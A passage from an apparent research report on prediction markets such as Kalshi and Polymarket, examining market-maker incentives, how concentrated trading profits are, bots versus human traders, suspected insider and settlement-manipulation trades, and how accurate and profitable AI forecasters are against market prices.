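Kalshi also shares some of its fee income with makers. Its Market Maker Program gives selected firms lower fees and different position limits if they promise to keep buy and sell offers in the market. Davis-Diver quotes Kalshi's membership agreement, which allows fee rebates, a share of fee revenue, and automatic cancellation of a maker's orders if its connection drops. The agreement acknowledges that these tools may give makers an advantage over other members. Michigan Public (2026) reports that makers also get access to data, and that some are ordinary users with large accounts.

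With these benefits, makers could wait longer before widening their spreads in response to AI forecasters. A maker who gets a rebate of half a cent per contract can afford to lose half a cent more per contract to informed traders. But takers pay most of the fees that fund the rebate, so part of the AI forecasters' profit would come from takers through those fees even if the spread stayed the same.

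It is unclear how much of the trading involves these firms. Kalshi's figure of about 5% of matched bids covers only large institutions, while Davis-Diver describes most makers as sophisticated trading firms and notes that Kalshi mostly does not disclose who they are. Kalshi also has an affiliated maker, Kalshi Trading. Outside researchers cannot resolve the disagreement because Kalshi's public records show which side of a trade was the maker but not who the maker was.

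Without account data, researchers also cannot follow a trader from one trade to the next, so the profit figures assume that makers hold every contract until it settles. If a maker sells Yes at 60 cents, buys it back as a taker at 40, and the market settles No, the trader gains 20 cents, but the calculation records a 60-cent gain for makers and a 40-cent loss for takers. The totals for makers and takers still add up to zero, but they describe roles in a trade, and one person or program can take both roles. Bartlett and O'Hara checked the assumption on Polymarket, where the blockchain records every account's trades, and found that makers held 92% of their positions in single-event markets until settlement. Researchers can also use those records to see which accounts won and which lost.

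## Who wins and who loses on Polymarket?

Polymarket matches orders in its own order book but settles every trade on Polygon, a public blockchain, so anyone can look up a trade's price, its size and the two wallets (accounts) that made it. Wallets are not labeled with names, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

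Researchers can use these records to add up what each account won and lost, including on contracts it resold before the event. Kalshi's anonymous data do not allow this. According to *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026), Polymarket collected no trading fees until January 2026, so before then nearly every dollar one account lost went to another.

### Most of the gains go to a few accounts

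*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) studies 588 million trades, worth $67 billion, from November 2022 to March 2026. It counts an account's profit as its cash balance plus the market value of the contracts it still held. The top 1% of profitable accounts took 76.5% of all profits.

One percent of the winners took three-quarters of the gains. Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, report that about 69% of traders in the study lost money, while Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026) puts the share in profit at about 40%. The researchers calculated profit in several ways, for example with and without unsettled contracts, which may explain the difference. The data covers 2.48 million wallets, so 1% of the winners is between about 7,700 and 9,900 wallets.

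Successful accounts mostly posted standing offers on contracts that then settled in their favour, while unsuccessful ones mostly accepted other people's offers. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, reports that an earlier version of the paper, covering 70 million trades up to October 2025, found that an account that only posted offers was nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one that only accepted them. The median user had never posted an offer.

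The researchers found that both the biggest winners and the biggest losers acted as market makers, so a casual user would not necessarily do better by posting offers.

Akey and colleagues' results suggest that most users would have kept more money by not trading.

Concentrated gains alone do not show that machines are trading. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits in 2015, and that 97% of Brazilian individuals who kept trading futures for more than 300 days lost money. A few accounts that bet thousands of times as much as everyone else will also take most of the gains and most of the losses, even if everyone chooses sides by coin toss.

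A *Washington Post* analysis of the same data, which FlowingData (2026) summarizes, found that Polymarket users lose money at roughly the same rate as online gamblers in Britain. Someone who would otherwise bet with a bookmaker may therefore be no worse off on Polymarket, even if a program wins the money.

### The typical user loses very little

Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* began with 16,836 accounts that had recently traded on ten popular events and followed the 11,989 that were active between 7 May and 19 June 2026. The median account spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. Starting from recent trades made frequent traders more likely to be included, so the typical Polymarket account probably trades less.

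The median is a poor guide to where the money comes from. In Pew's sample, 9% of accounts lost more than $1,000 and 32% lost less than $100. The first group must have lost at least $1.1 million in total, and the second at most about $0.4 million. Most of the losses therefore fall on a minority who trade a lot, and some of those accounts may be run by programs. Pew's figures, like those of Akey and colleagues, measure results against not trading.

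Gains were even more concentrated in betting on the US midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, which found that the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits, roughly $23 million, and that more than half of accounts lost money. Gains and losses are again measured against not trading. Luck probably matters more here than in three years of trading, because many races depend on the same national swing, so one correct guess could win dozens of bets.

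### Right 80% of the time and still losing

Joshua Della Vedova, a business-school professor at the University of San Diego, classified a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it traded or made at least 1,000 trades in all. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes his paper, which covers 222 million trades. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while bots picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million.

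A trader can be right more often than not and still lose money, because a contract's price determines how much a correct guess pays. Suppose one trader buys 100 different contracts at 85 cents after the news is out, while another buys 100 at 50 cents.

| | Buys at 85 cents | Buys at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on each correct contract | 15 cents | 50 cents |
| Loss on each wrong contract | 85 cents | 50 cents |
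| Correct contracts, out of 100 | 80 | 55 |
| Total gains | $12.00 | $27.50 |
| Total losses | $17.00 | $22.50 |
| Result | −$5.00 | +$5.00 |

A buyer who pays 85 cents a share has to be right 85% of the time to break even, while one who pays 50 cents has to be right only half the time. Ordinary traders who win 51.3% of the time therefore lose money if they pay more than 51.3 cents on average, and bots that win 49.9% of the time make money if they pay less than 49.9 cents.

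A win rate mostly reflects the prices at which someone buys. A trader who knows nothing will be right about 95% of the time by buying only at 95 cents, and will nearly always be wrong by buying only at 5 cents. In the earlier version of the study by Akey and colleagues, 63% of trades took place below 10 cents or above 90 cents.

Buying late does not itself lose money. Qin and Yang found that contracts trading at an average of 85.2 cents paid out about 1 cent more on average. A late buyer who pays a fair price breaks even before costs, so late buyers as a group must have been paying more than their contracts were worth.

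Della Vedova concludes that profit comes from "execution", the price a trader gets, and hardly at all from picking the right side. Among human traders, skill at one explained less than 1% of the variation in skill at the other. Bots entered their positions more than eight days before a contract settled, on average, and casual traders about three days before. This earlier entry accounted for roughly 70% of the bots' advantage. The rest came from earning the spread and placing orders better.

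He also studied 14.1 million stock-option contracts, where picking the right side and getting a good price were again largely separate skills, but the more accurate traders made more money. Losing money despite being accurate may therefore be specific to contracts where traders choose only which side to take and when to trade.

The $133 million figure measures bots' trading against not trading. The split into direction and execution also measures each price against a benchmark, so it is closer to the fair-price baseline. Della Vedova acknowledges that the split depends on the benchmark. With the volume-weighted average price of all trades, a common benchmark, skill at execution appears about a fifth as persistent.

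Most bots lose money too, according to Silverman and colleagues, who applied Della Vedova's definition to every wallet active since the start of 2025. Bots as a group gained $131 million, mostly through 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000. Pew also found that most accounts that made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks lost money, with the typical one losing about $140. All of these accounts would be bots under Della Vedova's definition.

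### How many winners are skilled?

Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung think information matters a great deal. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram writes that about 3% of accounts earn profits persistently and do most of the "price discovery", moving prices toward the right value. The other accounts trade more but do not make prices more accurate.

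Their study covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. According to LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?*, it includes only accounts with at least ten trades. To separate skill from luck, the researchers replayed each account's trades 10,000 times with the sides chosen at random. They counted an account as skilled if fewer than 5% of the random versions did as well as the real one.

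*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) gives the results.

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of all gains |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners and market makers | Under 3.5% | Just over 30% |
| Winners whose profit could be luck | 29% | About 69% |
| Losers | About 67% | None |

The test classified 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled. That count is weak evidence of skill, because up to 5% would pass by luck if everyone chose sides at random and paid no trading costs. Passing a second time is much better evidence. According to The Jerusalem Post, 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on a separate set, compared with about 10% of actively managed mutual funds in a similar test.

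Luck explains many of the largest fortunes. Only 12% of the biggest winners did better than random versions of their own trading, and about 60% of the "lucky" winners lost money on a separate set of events. This casts doubt on a finding in the earlier version of the paper by Akey and colleagues, that the top 2% of traders held contracts that settled 8 to 15 cents above the price paid. Edelstein takes this as proof of skill, but if traders picked contracts by coin toss, the biggest winners would also hold contracts that settled well above the price they paid.

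The table also qualifies Gomez-Cram's statement that the majority's losses fund the informed minority. By these figures, about 69 cents of every dollar gained went to accounts that the test cannot distinguish from lucky ones. Some of those accounts may be skilled, since the test can easily miss skill in accounts with only a few dozen trades.

If prices are fair, a trader who picks sides at random and pays the posted prices breaks even on average, apart from the spread. The test is therefore closest to a fair-price baseline, while the losers' totals compare trading with not trading.

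### Information or better prices?

Della Vedova credits execution and Gomez-Cram's group credits information, but the measure of each also captures some of the other. The table shows how their methods would probably treat the same traders.

| Trader | Della Vedova's method | Gomez-Cram's method |
|---|---|---|
| Posts offers to buy at 48 cents and sell at 52, with no view on the event | Good execution | Market maker, or skilled if the account is too small to count as one |
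| Researches an event, buys at 50 cents, and sees the price reach 60 within days | Good execution, because of early entry | Skilled |
| Buys at 85 cents after the news, when 85 is fair | Good direction, poor execution | Neither skilled nor unskilled |

The researcher in the second row is an informed trader in the ordinary sense, because she knew that 50 cents was too low, but Della Vedova's method records her advantage as a good entry price. The trader in the first row knows nothing about the event, but the random test could count the spread as skill, because reversing the sides of the trades would turn a 2-cent profit into a 2-cent loss.

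Entering early cannot fully explain the bots' profits. If a contract is fairly priced at 50 cents, its price will rise about as often as it falls, so someone who buys early and at random gains nothing on average. Early buyers make money only if they choose the underpriced side or buy below the midpoint between the bid and ask prices. To choose the underpriced side, they need either a better estimate of the event's probability or knowledge of a bias, such as traders overpaying for Yes.

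The results also depend on how the studies group accounts. Della Vedova found that no type of trader picked winners more often than prices implied, but his bot category includes many losing accounts. That average could hide a few accounts with excellent information, which a test of each account would find. Gomez-Cram's group also found that skilled accounts' orders predict both the next price change and the final result. A program that only collected the spread would not produce that pattern, because it buys when others are selling.

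*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examines makers on Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts over about 24 hours. Makers gained $45,300 and ordinary accounts lost $66,700. Only 9% of the makers' profit came from buying and selling before settlement, such as buying at 48 cents and reselling at 52. The rest came from contracts they held until settlement. Like makers on Kalshi, they earned most of their money because takers had overpaid for the side that lost.

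Some traders profit without forecasting the outcome or waiting for the market to resolve. For example, a trader who buys Yes for 46 cents and No for 52 cents has paid 98 cents for a pair that Polymarket will exchange for $1. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an estimate of about $40 million in profits from this and closely related kinds of trades.

The studies agree more than their titles suggest. They find that a small group of accounts buys at lower prices than everyone else, and that some of those accounts keep doing so. The accounts' records do not show how much of the discount comes from knowing more about the event. It is a separate question whether the automated accounts make forecasts at all.

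### Accounts that may have had inside information

In the hours before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, six new wallets bought Yes contracts on a US strike by that date, some for as little as 10 cents. According to Mitts and Ofir, they made about $1.2 million. The traders on the other side held No contracts, which cost up to 90 cents and must have looked fairly safe.

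Mitts and Ofir's estimate of $143 million in anomalous profit comes from a score that combines five signals: the size of a bet relative to other people's, its size relative to the trader's own habits, its profitability, its timing, and whether the trader bet on only one side. The score flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, and the flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would produce.

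The score selects for profitable bets, which explains part of that win rate. The estimate could be too low, since the screen covers only purchases and leaves out positions under $500. The estimate measures what suspicious accounts gained compared with not trading, and the researchers acknowledge that some of those accounts may have been hedging other positions.

Other counts of likely insiders are small. Gomez-Cram's group identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on inside information, compared with 54,477 skilled accounts. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) classified 556 of 12,355 wallets that had bet on long shots as potential insiders and 760 as bots. Akey and colleagues examined how the most successful accounts traded and concluded that insider trading probably does not explain their profits.

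### Losing money when the spread is zero

An uninformed trader can also lose money to manipulation, even without paying a spread or trading against anyone with better information. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds and push its price above the starting price.

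In the model, the possibility of manipulation hurts ordinary buyers even when nobody manipulates the price. Everyone can see that somebody has bought the "Up" contract, but market makers on the Bitcoin exchange cannot tell whether the buyer is a manipulator. They treat a late purchase of Bitcoin as a possible attempt to push up the price, so they raise their price by less than they otherwise would. Good news then moves the closing price less, and "Up" wins less often. A manipulator can make up for this by pushing the price harder, but an ordinary buyer cannot.

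Suppose the contract costs 50 cents on either side, with no spread. After someone buys "Up", it has a 47% chance of winning, and the same is true of "Down". Buyers on both sides therefore lose 3 cents per contract on average. An uninformed crowd that splits evenly would break even at a zero spread only if the chance of the event did not depend on what people buy. Part of the 3 cents goes to the manipulators, and part goes to the contract's market maker, who sold for 50 cents something worth 47.

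The trading records fit the model. After Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026, net orders on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the ten seconds before each window closed. The resulting price changes partly reversed within the next ten seconds, which would not happen if real news had caused them.

Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 in all, as manipulated. A side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time in manipulated windows where the late trading went against it.

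Researchers identified 821 of about 243,000 wallets as manipulators. These wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million.

Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by looking for wallets that profited in those windows, so some of them may have been lucky. A change in Polymarket's rules provides stronger evidence. In August 2026 it began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, so pushing the price in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The burst of late orders largely disappeared, and late trading no longer overturned results more often than usual. The wallets that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after, although lucky wallets would also have stopped winning.

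This is the only one of these studies that comes close to comparing the same market with and without one kind of trader. It measures the cost of manipulation, which requires money and good timing rather than a forecast.

### Would people have lost as much without the machines?

In Della Vedova's data, everyone except the bots lost about $133 million in total, not counting fees and subsidies. By William Wang's law of conservation, they would have broken even as a group without the bots, so $133 million is a fair estimate of how much money moved from them to the bots.

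Ordinary takers might have lost the money even without bots. People with more patience or larger accounts might have posted the same offers and collected the same overpayments. Some trades might not have happened, because nobody would have offered to take the other side. None of the account studies covers Polymarket without machines, so ordinary users' large losses do not show that machines caused them.

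Changes in the cost of trading give only a hint of who wins and who loses. In *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, Tsang and Yang (2026) estimated Kyle's λ, a measure of how far an order moves the price, for the 2024 US presidential election market. It fell from about 0.518 in the early months to 0.01 by October, so an order of the same size moved the price about one-fiftieth as much. The combined price of Yes and No also moved closer to $1.

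This compares one market at two dates, and much besides the number of bots changed between them. The election was closer, far more people were trading, and a few very large bettors had arrived. Lower price impact also doesn't mean that uninformed traders lose less in total. In Kyle's model, more uninformed trading lowers price impact but raises the informed trader's profit.

The estimates also depend on the method. Over Polymarket's whole history, Qin and Yang mostly found negative values of λ, which would mean that buying lowers the price. They suspect this comes from how makers behave as a contract approaches settlement.

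Even the $133 million depends on which traders count as bots. A person who makes three trades a day for a year is a bot under Della Vedova's definition. *How much of Polymarket is bots?*, by Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, instead looks for wallets that trade in every hour of the day. About 1 in 200 wallets do, and they place more than 60% of the trades. An AI forecaster that researched each question for hours and placed two orders a day for a year would count as a person under both definitions.

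## Are the winning machines better forecasters or only faster traders?

Bots gained $133 million on Polymarket in Della Vedova's data, but that total does not show how they earned it. A machine can profit by reacting to news first, by waiting for someone to accept its offer, or by estimating an event's probability more accurately than the market price, and different people lose money in each case.

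### Three ways to gain on one contract

Suppose a trader buys a Yes contract at price *P* when the midpoint is *m*. A minute later the midpoint is *m′*, and at settlement the contract is worth *z*, which is $1 or nothing. The profit is

$$z - P = (m - P) + (m' - m) + (z - m')$$

The first term is the gain from patience. It is positive for a maker, who buys below the midpoint, and negative for a taker. The second term is the gain from speed, measured by how far the price moves just after the trade. The third is the gain from a better estimate, although on any single event it is mostly luck. The table gives invented average results for the rain contract, in cents.

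| Trader | Patience | Speed | Estimate | Total | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fast bot buys at 60 just after a storm warning, and the midpoint goes from 58 to 66 | −2 | +8 | 0 | +6 | The maker who could not cancel in time |
| A patient bot buys at 56 through a standing offer, and the midpoint stays at 58 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | The taker who wanted to sell at once |
| An AI forecaster buys at 60 after an hour of research, the midpoint stays at 58 and the true chance is 68% | −2 | 0 | +10 | +8 | The maker who sold at 60 |

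Without the AI forecaster, the maker in the first row would probably have lost to the next-fastest bot, as in the London races. The taker in the second row would have paid the half-spread to some other maker. The maker in the third row might have kept the money, because perhaps nobody else would have done the research. An AI forecaster is therefore most likely to change who ends up with less when it trades on better estimates.

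### How accurate are AI forecasters now?

Metaculus is a website where forecasters compete for accuracy scores instead of trading. Its FutureEval tournaments compare AI forecasters with ten "Pro Forecasters", people whom the site chooses for their records. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, explains the method. The ten AI forecasters that do best on a separate set of questions form a team, and its forecast is usually the median of theirs. On a yes-or-no question, the team's score against the Pros is

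$$100 \times \ln\frac{b}{h}$$

where *b* is the probability that the AI team gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the Pros gave. If the AI team said 54% and the Pros said 60%, the score is −10.5.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores since 2024. The third column translates each average into a single forecast.

| Tournament | AI team's average score against the Pros | AI team's equivalent forecast when the Pros say 60% | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
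|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% | No |

The summer gap of 0.26 points per question is tiny compared with how much scores vary between questions (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the data were compatible with anything from a Pro lead of 4.9 points to an AI lead of 2.4.

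The Pros also had three days for each question in the spring, while the AI forecasters had an hour and a half. Similar accuracy in far less time is worth a lot to a trader, because mispriced contracts don't stay mispriced for long.

Most AI forecasters are much worse than the ten best. In the summer, a team of all 274 AI forecasters scored −12.08 against the Pros. In the individual rankings, four of the ten Pros beat every AI forecaster, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

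The Forecasting Research Institute runs another test, ForecastBench, which uses "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, as its human benchmark. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from them. The closest, built by Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 for the difference. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16.

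The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for questions that the human forecasters never saw. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the AI systems may simply be copying market prices, and points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters for trading because a forecaster that repeats the price has no reason to trade.

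### The price is a harder opponent

An AI forecaster makes money by beating the market price, not by matching good human forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts on questions from prediction platforms. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

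Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close, and each beat the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Testing them alone is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. However, the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions.

ForecastBench scores entries against the price on the day forecasts are due, but the price on its question sheet is ten days older. This put entries that relied on the older price at a disadvantage. The comparison is still the right one for trading, because traders have to trade at the current price.

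The benchmark's own basic models forecast less accurately than the market price, even when they were given that price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

These tests may understate what a trader can do, because an entrant has to answer every question and a trader can skip the ones where the price looks right. They may also overstate it, because some questions come from Manifold, which uses play money, and Metaculus, which has no trading. Forecasts on those sites may be easier to beat than Kalshi's prices.

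### Turning a better estimate into money

A forecaster who is more accurate than the market price can still lose money by betting the wrong amounts. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) point to an AI leaderboard on which several models were more accurate than the market, yet all of them lost money when their forecasts were used to place bets. They prove that a forecaster who scores better than the price can always make an expected profit if the market is liquid enough and the size of each bet is derived from the rule used to score the forecasts.

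The Brier score is a common rule, and for a yes-or-no question it is the squared error of the forecast. If an event happens, a forecast of 70% has an error of 0.3 and a score of 0.09, and lower scores are better. With *p* for the estimate and *q* for the price, the matching bet is to buy 2*K*(*p* − *q*) Yes contracts, or No contracts if the number is negative. *K* is any amount that sets the scale of the betting. The profit is then

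$$K\left[(z-q)^2 - (z-p)^2\right] + K(p-q)^2 - C$$

The first term measures how much better the estimate scored than the price. The second is never negative and grows with the gap between the estimate and the price. *C* is the cost of trading, including the spread, price impact and fees. Without *C*, the expression simplifies to 2*K*(*p* − *q*)(*z* − *q*), which is the number of contracts times the gain on each.

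Suppose a rain contract costs 60 cents, the true chance of rain is 68%, and *K* is $500. The table shows the average result for three AI forecasters before trading costs.

| Estimate | Bet | From accuracy | From disagreement | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 Yes | +$3 | +$5 | +$8 |
| 80% | 200 Yes | −$4 | +$20 | +$16 |
| 50% | 100 No | −$13 | +$5 | −$8 |

The forecaster at 80% is further from the truth than the price is, but it earns the most because it is on the right side of the price and bets more. A profit therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is more accurate than the market. The theorem proves the converse, that a forecaster more accurate than the price will profit on average if its trading costs are smaller than the disagreement term.

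For a yes-or-no contract, this means the cost per contract must be less than half the gap between the estimate and the price. A taker on Kalshi who pays a half-spread of 3 cents and a fee of 1.7 cents needs a gap of more than 9.4 cents for the guarantee to hold. The forecaster at 70% barely meets this requirement, and its $8 falls to about $3.30 after costs. A forecaster at 65% might still profit, but only if the true probability is far enough from the price.

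Gu and colleagues also show that any betting rule essentially different from the one in their theorem can lose money for a forecaster that is more accurate than the price. In their example, an event has three possible outcomes, with prices of 80, 10 and 10 cents and true chances of 10%, 10% and 80%. A forecaster estimates 64%, 32% and 4%, which is wrong but closer to the truth than the prices by the Brier score. It loses an average of 28 cents per dollar staked with Kelly bets, because the Kelly formula treats the forecaster's estimates as the true chances, but it gains with the bets from the theorem.

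Gu and colleagues simulated bets using 94,453 archived forecasts that 18 models had made about Kalshi and Polymarket events. With Brier-sized bets, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 39% of the money staked, Claude Fable 5 gained 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 27%. All three were more accurate than the market price. A version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the price but still gained 17%. Most of the 18 models lost money.

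Real trading would probably earn lower returns than these. The simulation charged the spread but assumed that bets never moved the price, and the best results stand out partly because they were picked from many models and versions. One of the five researchers works for Kalshi's research arm, which has an interest in people believing that skilled traders make money on its exchange.

### Tests with real money

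Zhang and colleagues funded six models with $10,000 each, and the models could win only by making better estimates. They could only place orders that filled immediately, so they always paid the spread, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, which is too slow to compete on speed.

Trading costs might explain much of the models' losses on Kalshi, where they made 2,916 trades and lost about $5 on each. On a contract priced at 50 cents, the half-spread and fee come to about 9% of what a taker pays, so a model whose estimates were as accurate as the market price would also lose $5 on a trade of about $55. If the average trade was much smaller, the models' estimates must have been less accurate than the price.

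On Polymarket, where the models could choose their own questions, they lost an average of 1.1% over four weeks, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi in the same period. They may have chosen their questions better or faced easier prices, and Zhang and colleagues cannot tell which. Some also traded very little, with one model making no trades and another making 18.

A later test by Gu and colleagues did much better. They gave Gemini 3 a $200 Kalshi account for 26 days in April and May 2026, with bets sized by their rule and adjusted every two hours. The account grew to $360.67 after $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%, so a few trades produced most of the gain.

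The test left out contracts with ambiguous rules and question types that language models are known to handle badly, and these exclusions may be as important as the bet sizes. An account this small can also trade without moving prices much, unlike one with $1 million. The result is encouraging evidence that an AI forecaster can cover its costs as a taker, but 26 days is too short to show that the profit would last.

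Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money betting on a re-created Premier League season in a test by the start-up General Reasoning. Soccer matches are heavily studied, so a general-purpose model is unlikely to know much that the odds don't already reflect.

### The founders' profits

The people reporting the largest gains sell AI forecasts. The founder of Preseen told Astral Codex Ten about turning $35 into $2 million. A founder of FutureSearch said its portfolio had beaten the stock market by 25%, using bets designed not to depend on the market's overall direction.

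Luck could produce either result, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to tell a blogger about them. Preseen's founder multiplied the money by about 57,000. With fair bets, the chance of doing that is at most 1 in 57,000, because the average result has to equal the starting amount. If 57,000 people each put in $35 and bet as boldly as possible, about one would reach $2 million by luck. The random-trading test by Gomez-Cram and colleagues suggests that luck accounts for most of the biggest winners on Polymarket.

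Skill could also produce this gain without an enormous advantage. Suppose a system finds contracts at 50 cents that have a 55% chance of paying out, after all costs, and stakes the Kelly amount, which is 10% of the account. The account grows by about 0.5% per bet on average, so it takes about 2,200 bets to grow 57,000-fold, or roughly ten bets a day for seven months. Astral Codex Ten describes such systems as betting on hundreds of markets every week.

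The calculation does not hold as the account grows. With $1 million, each bet would be $100,000, enough to exhaust most order books and push the price past the system's estimate. The founder said the growth could not continue because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and others with similar systems were competing for the rest.

Outsiders can check how well Preseen's systems forecast. According to Wilson, two of them finished second and fifth among 173 AI forecasters in the spring FutureEval tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that Preseen came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the rankings are public. They make the founder's story more believable than a similar one from an unknown account, though outsiders still have only his word for the $2 million profit.

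If the account is accurate, checking more contracts may have mattered more than forecasting them better. A skilled person might need hours to find a mispriced contract and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected, so many obscure contracts would go unchecked. A machine no more accurate than that person could check all of them. The losers would include makers and small traders in neglected markets, some of whom would have kept their money if all the traders had been human.

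### When the AI forecaster is the one who pays

An AI forecaster whose estimates are worse than the market price loses money to the people it trades with. In the table above, the forecaster at 50% loses an average of $8 to whoever takes the other side of its No contracts. When a taker with no advantage trades at 50 cents, about 63% of the trading cost goes to the maker and 37% goes to the exchange as a fee.

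Other takers can gain too, because weak AI forecasters help makers cover their losses to strong ones. In the earlier break-even example, 80 uninformed people traded alongside 20 AI forecasters that were right 70% of the time, and makers charged a half-spread of 4 cents. Adding 100 AI forecasters whose estimates are no better than the price would let makers break even with a smaller half-spread.

| | Without the weak AI forecasters | With them |
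|---|---|---|
| Half-spread | 4 cents | 2 cents |
| 80 uninformed people | −$3.20 | −$1.60 |
| 100 weak AI forecasters | – | −$2.00 |
| 20 strong AI forecasters | +$3.20 | +$3.60 |

The people's losses fall by half, and most of the strong AI forecasters' profit comes from the owners of the weak ones. This is the opposite of the usual worry about machines in these markets. The FutureEval results suggest that weak AI forecasters are common.

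The benefit depends on market makers competing and on weak AI forecasters making different mistakes. If many of the forecasters run on the same model and misread the same article, market makers mistake their orders for informed ones and move the price away from the event's true probability. People who trade against the error gain, and people who rely on the new price to estimate that probability lose.

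It also lasts only as long as someone funds the weak AI forecasters. An owner whose account loses a quarter of its money in two months, as the six did on average, will not keep trading for long unless they are running an experiment or enjoy the betting. As the weak forecasters leave, the strong ones' share of trading rises.

### What share of the profit comes from forecasting?

Nobody yet knows how much of the machines' profit comes from better estimates, but the Polymarket data give a rough upper limit. Most of the gain from forecasting would come from entering early, which Della Vedova credited with about 70% of the bots' advantage, so better estimates accounted for at most about $93 million of the $133 million. The true figure could be far lower, because a bot can also enter early just to exploit the high price of Yes.

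The limit is also loose in the other direction. When a maker uses a forecast to decide which offers to post, some of the money it earns from that forecast looks like a reward for patience.

Researchers could better answer this question by measuring how much patience, speed and estimates each contribute to a trade's result. For Polymarket accounts, they would need to record the order book as trading happens, because the blockchain stores completed trades but not the standing offers around them. Large orders would still distort the measurement, because the price changes they cause would be counted as speed. An account that always buys No would also appear to estimate well, even if it made no estimates.

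To tell whether a system profits from better forecasts or only from faster trades, researchers need to know what probabilities it estimated before it traded. The simplest evidence would be a list of those estimates, each with the time, the market price and any order that followed. Gu and colleagues published a trading log for their $200 account, but the companies that report the largest profits have published nothing comparable.

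## Who pays when a sponsor funds the market maker?

When market makers in an order book lose money to AI forecasters, they can widen the spread and recover the loss from other traders. Some markets replace these market makers with a formula and a sponsor who covers its losses. The formula does not react to losses, so an AI forecaster's profit can come from the sponsor instead of from other traders.

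### A formula that always quotes a price

An automated market maker is a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices set by a formula. *Automated Market Makers for Prediction Markets*, a guide from the blockchain developer Gnosis, describes it as a bot that always has contracts for every outcome in stock.

Robin Hanson designed the best-known formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, for questions on which ordinary markets fail. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) gives the example of an event that one person knows something about, while everyone else knows that they know nothing. Nobody will trade with that person, so an order book never reveals the information. A sponsor's money solves this problem, and the one in Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, because traders as a group can then make a profit.

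Let *q*_Y and *q*_N be the numbers of Yes and No contracts that the market maker has sold. The formula starts from a cost function:

$$C = b\,\ln\left(e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}\right)$$

A trader pays the difference between *C* after the trade and *C* before it. The price of a very small purchase of Yes is

$$p = \frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}}$$

The sponsor chooses *b*. A larger *b* means traders must buy more contracts to move the price. The price is 50 cents when the market maker has sold nothing. If *b* is $100, someone who then buys about 139 Yes contracts pays about $92 and raises the price to 80 cents.

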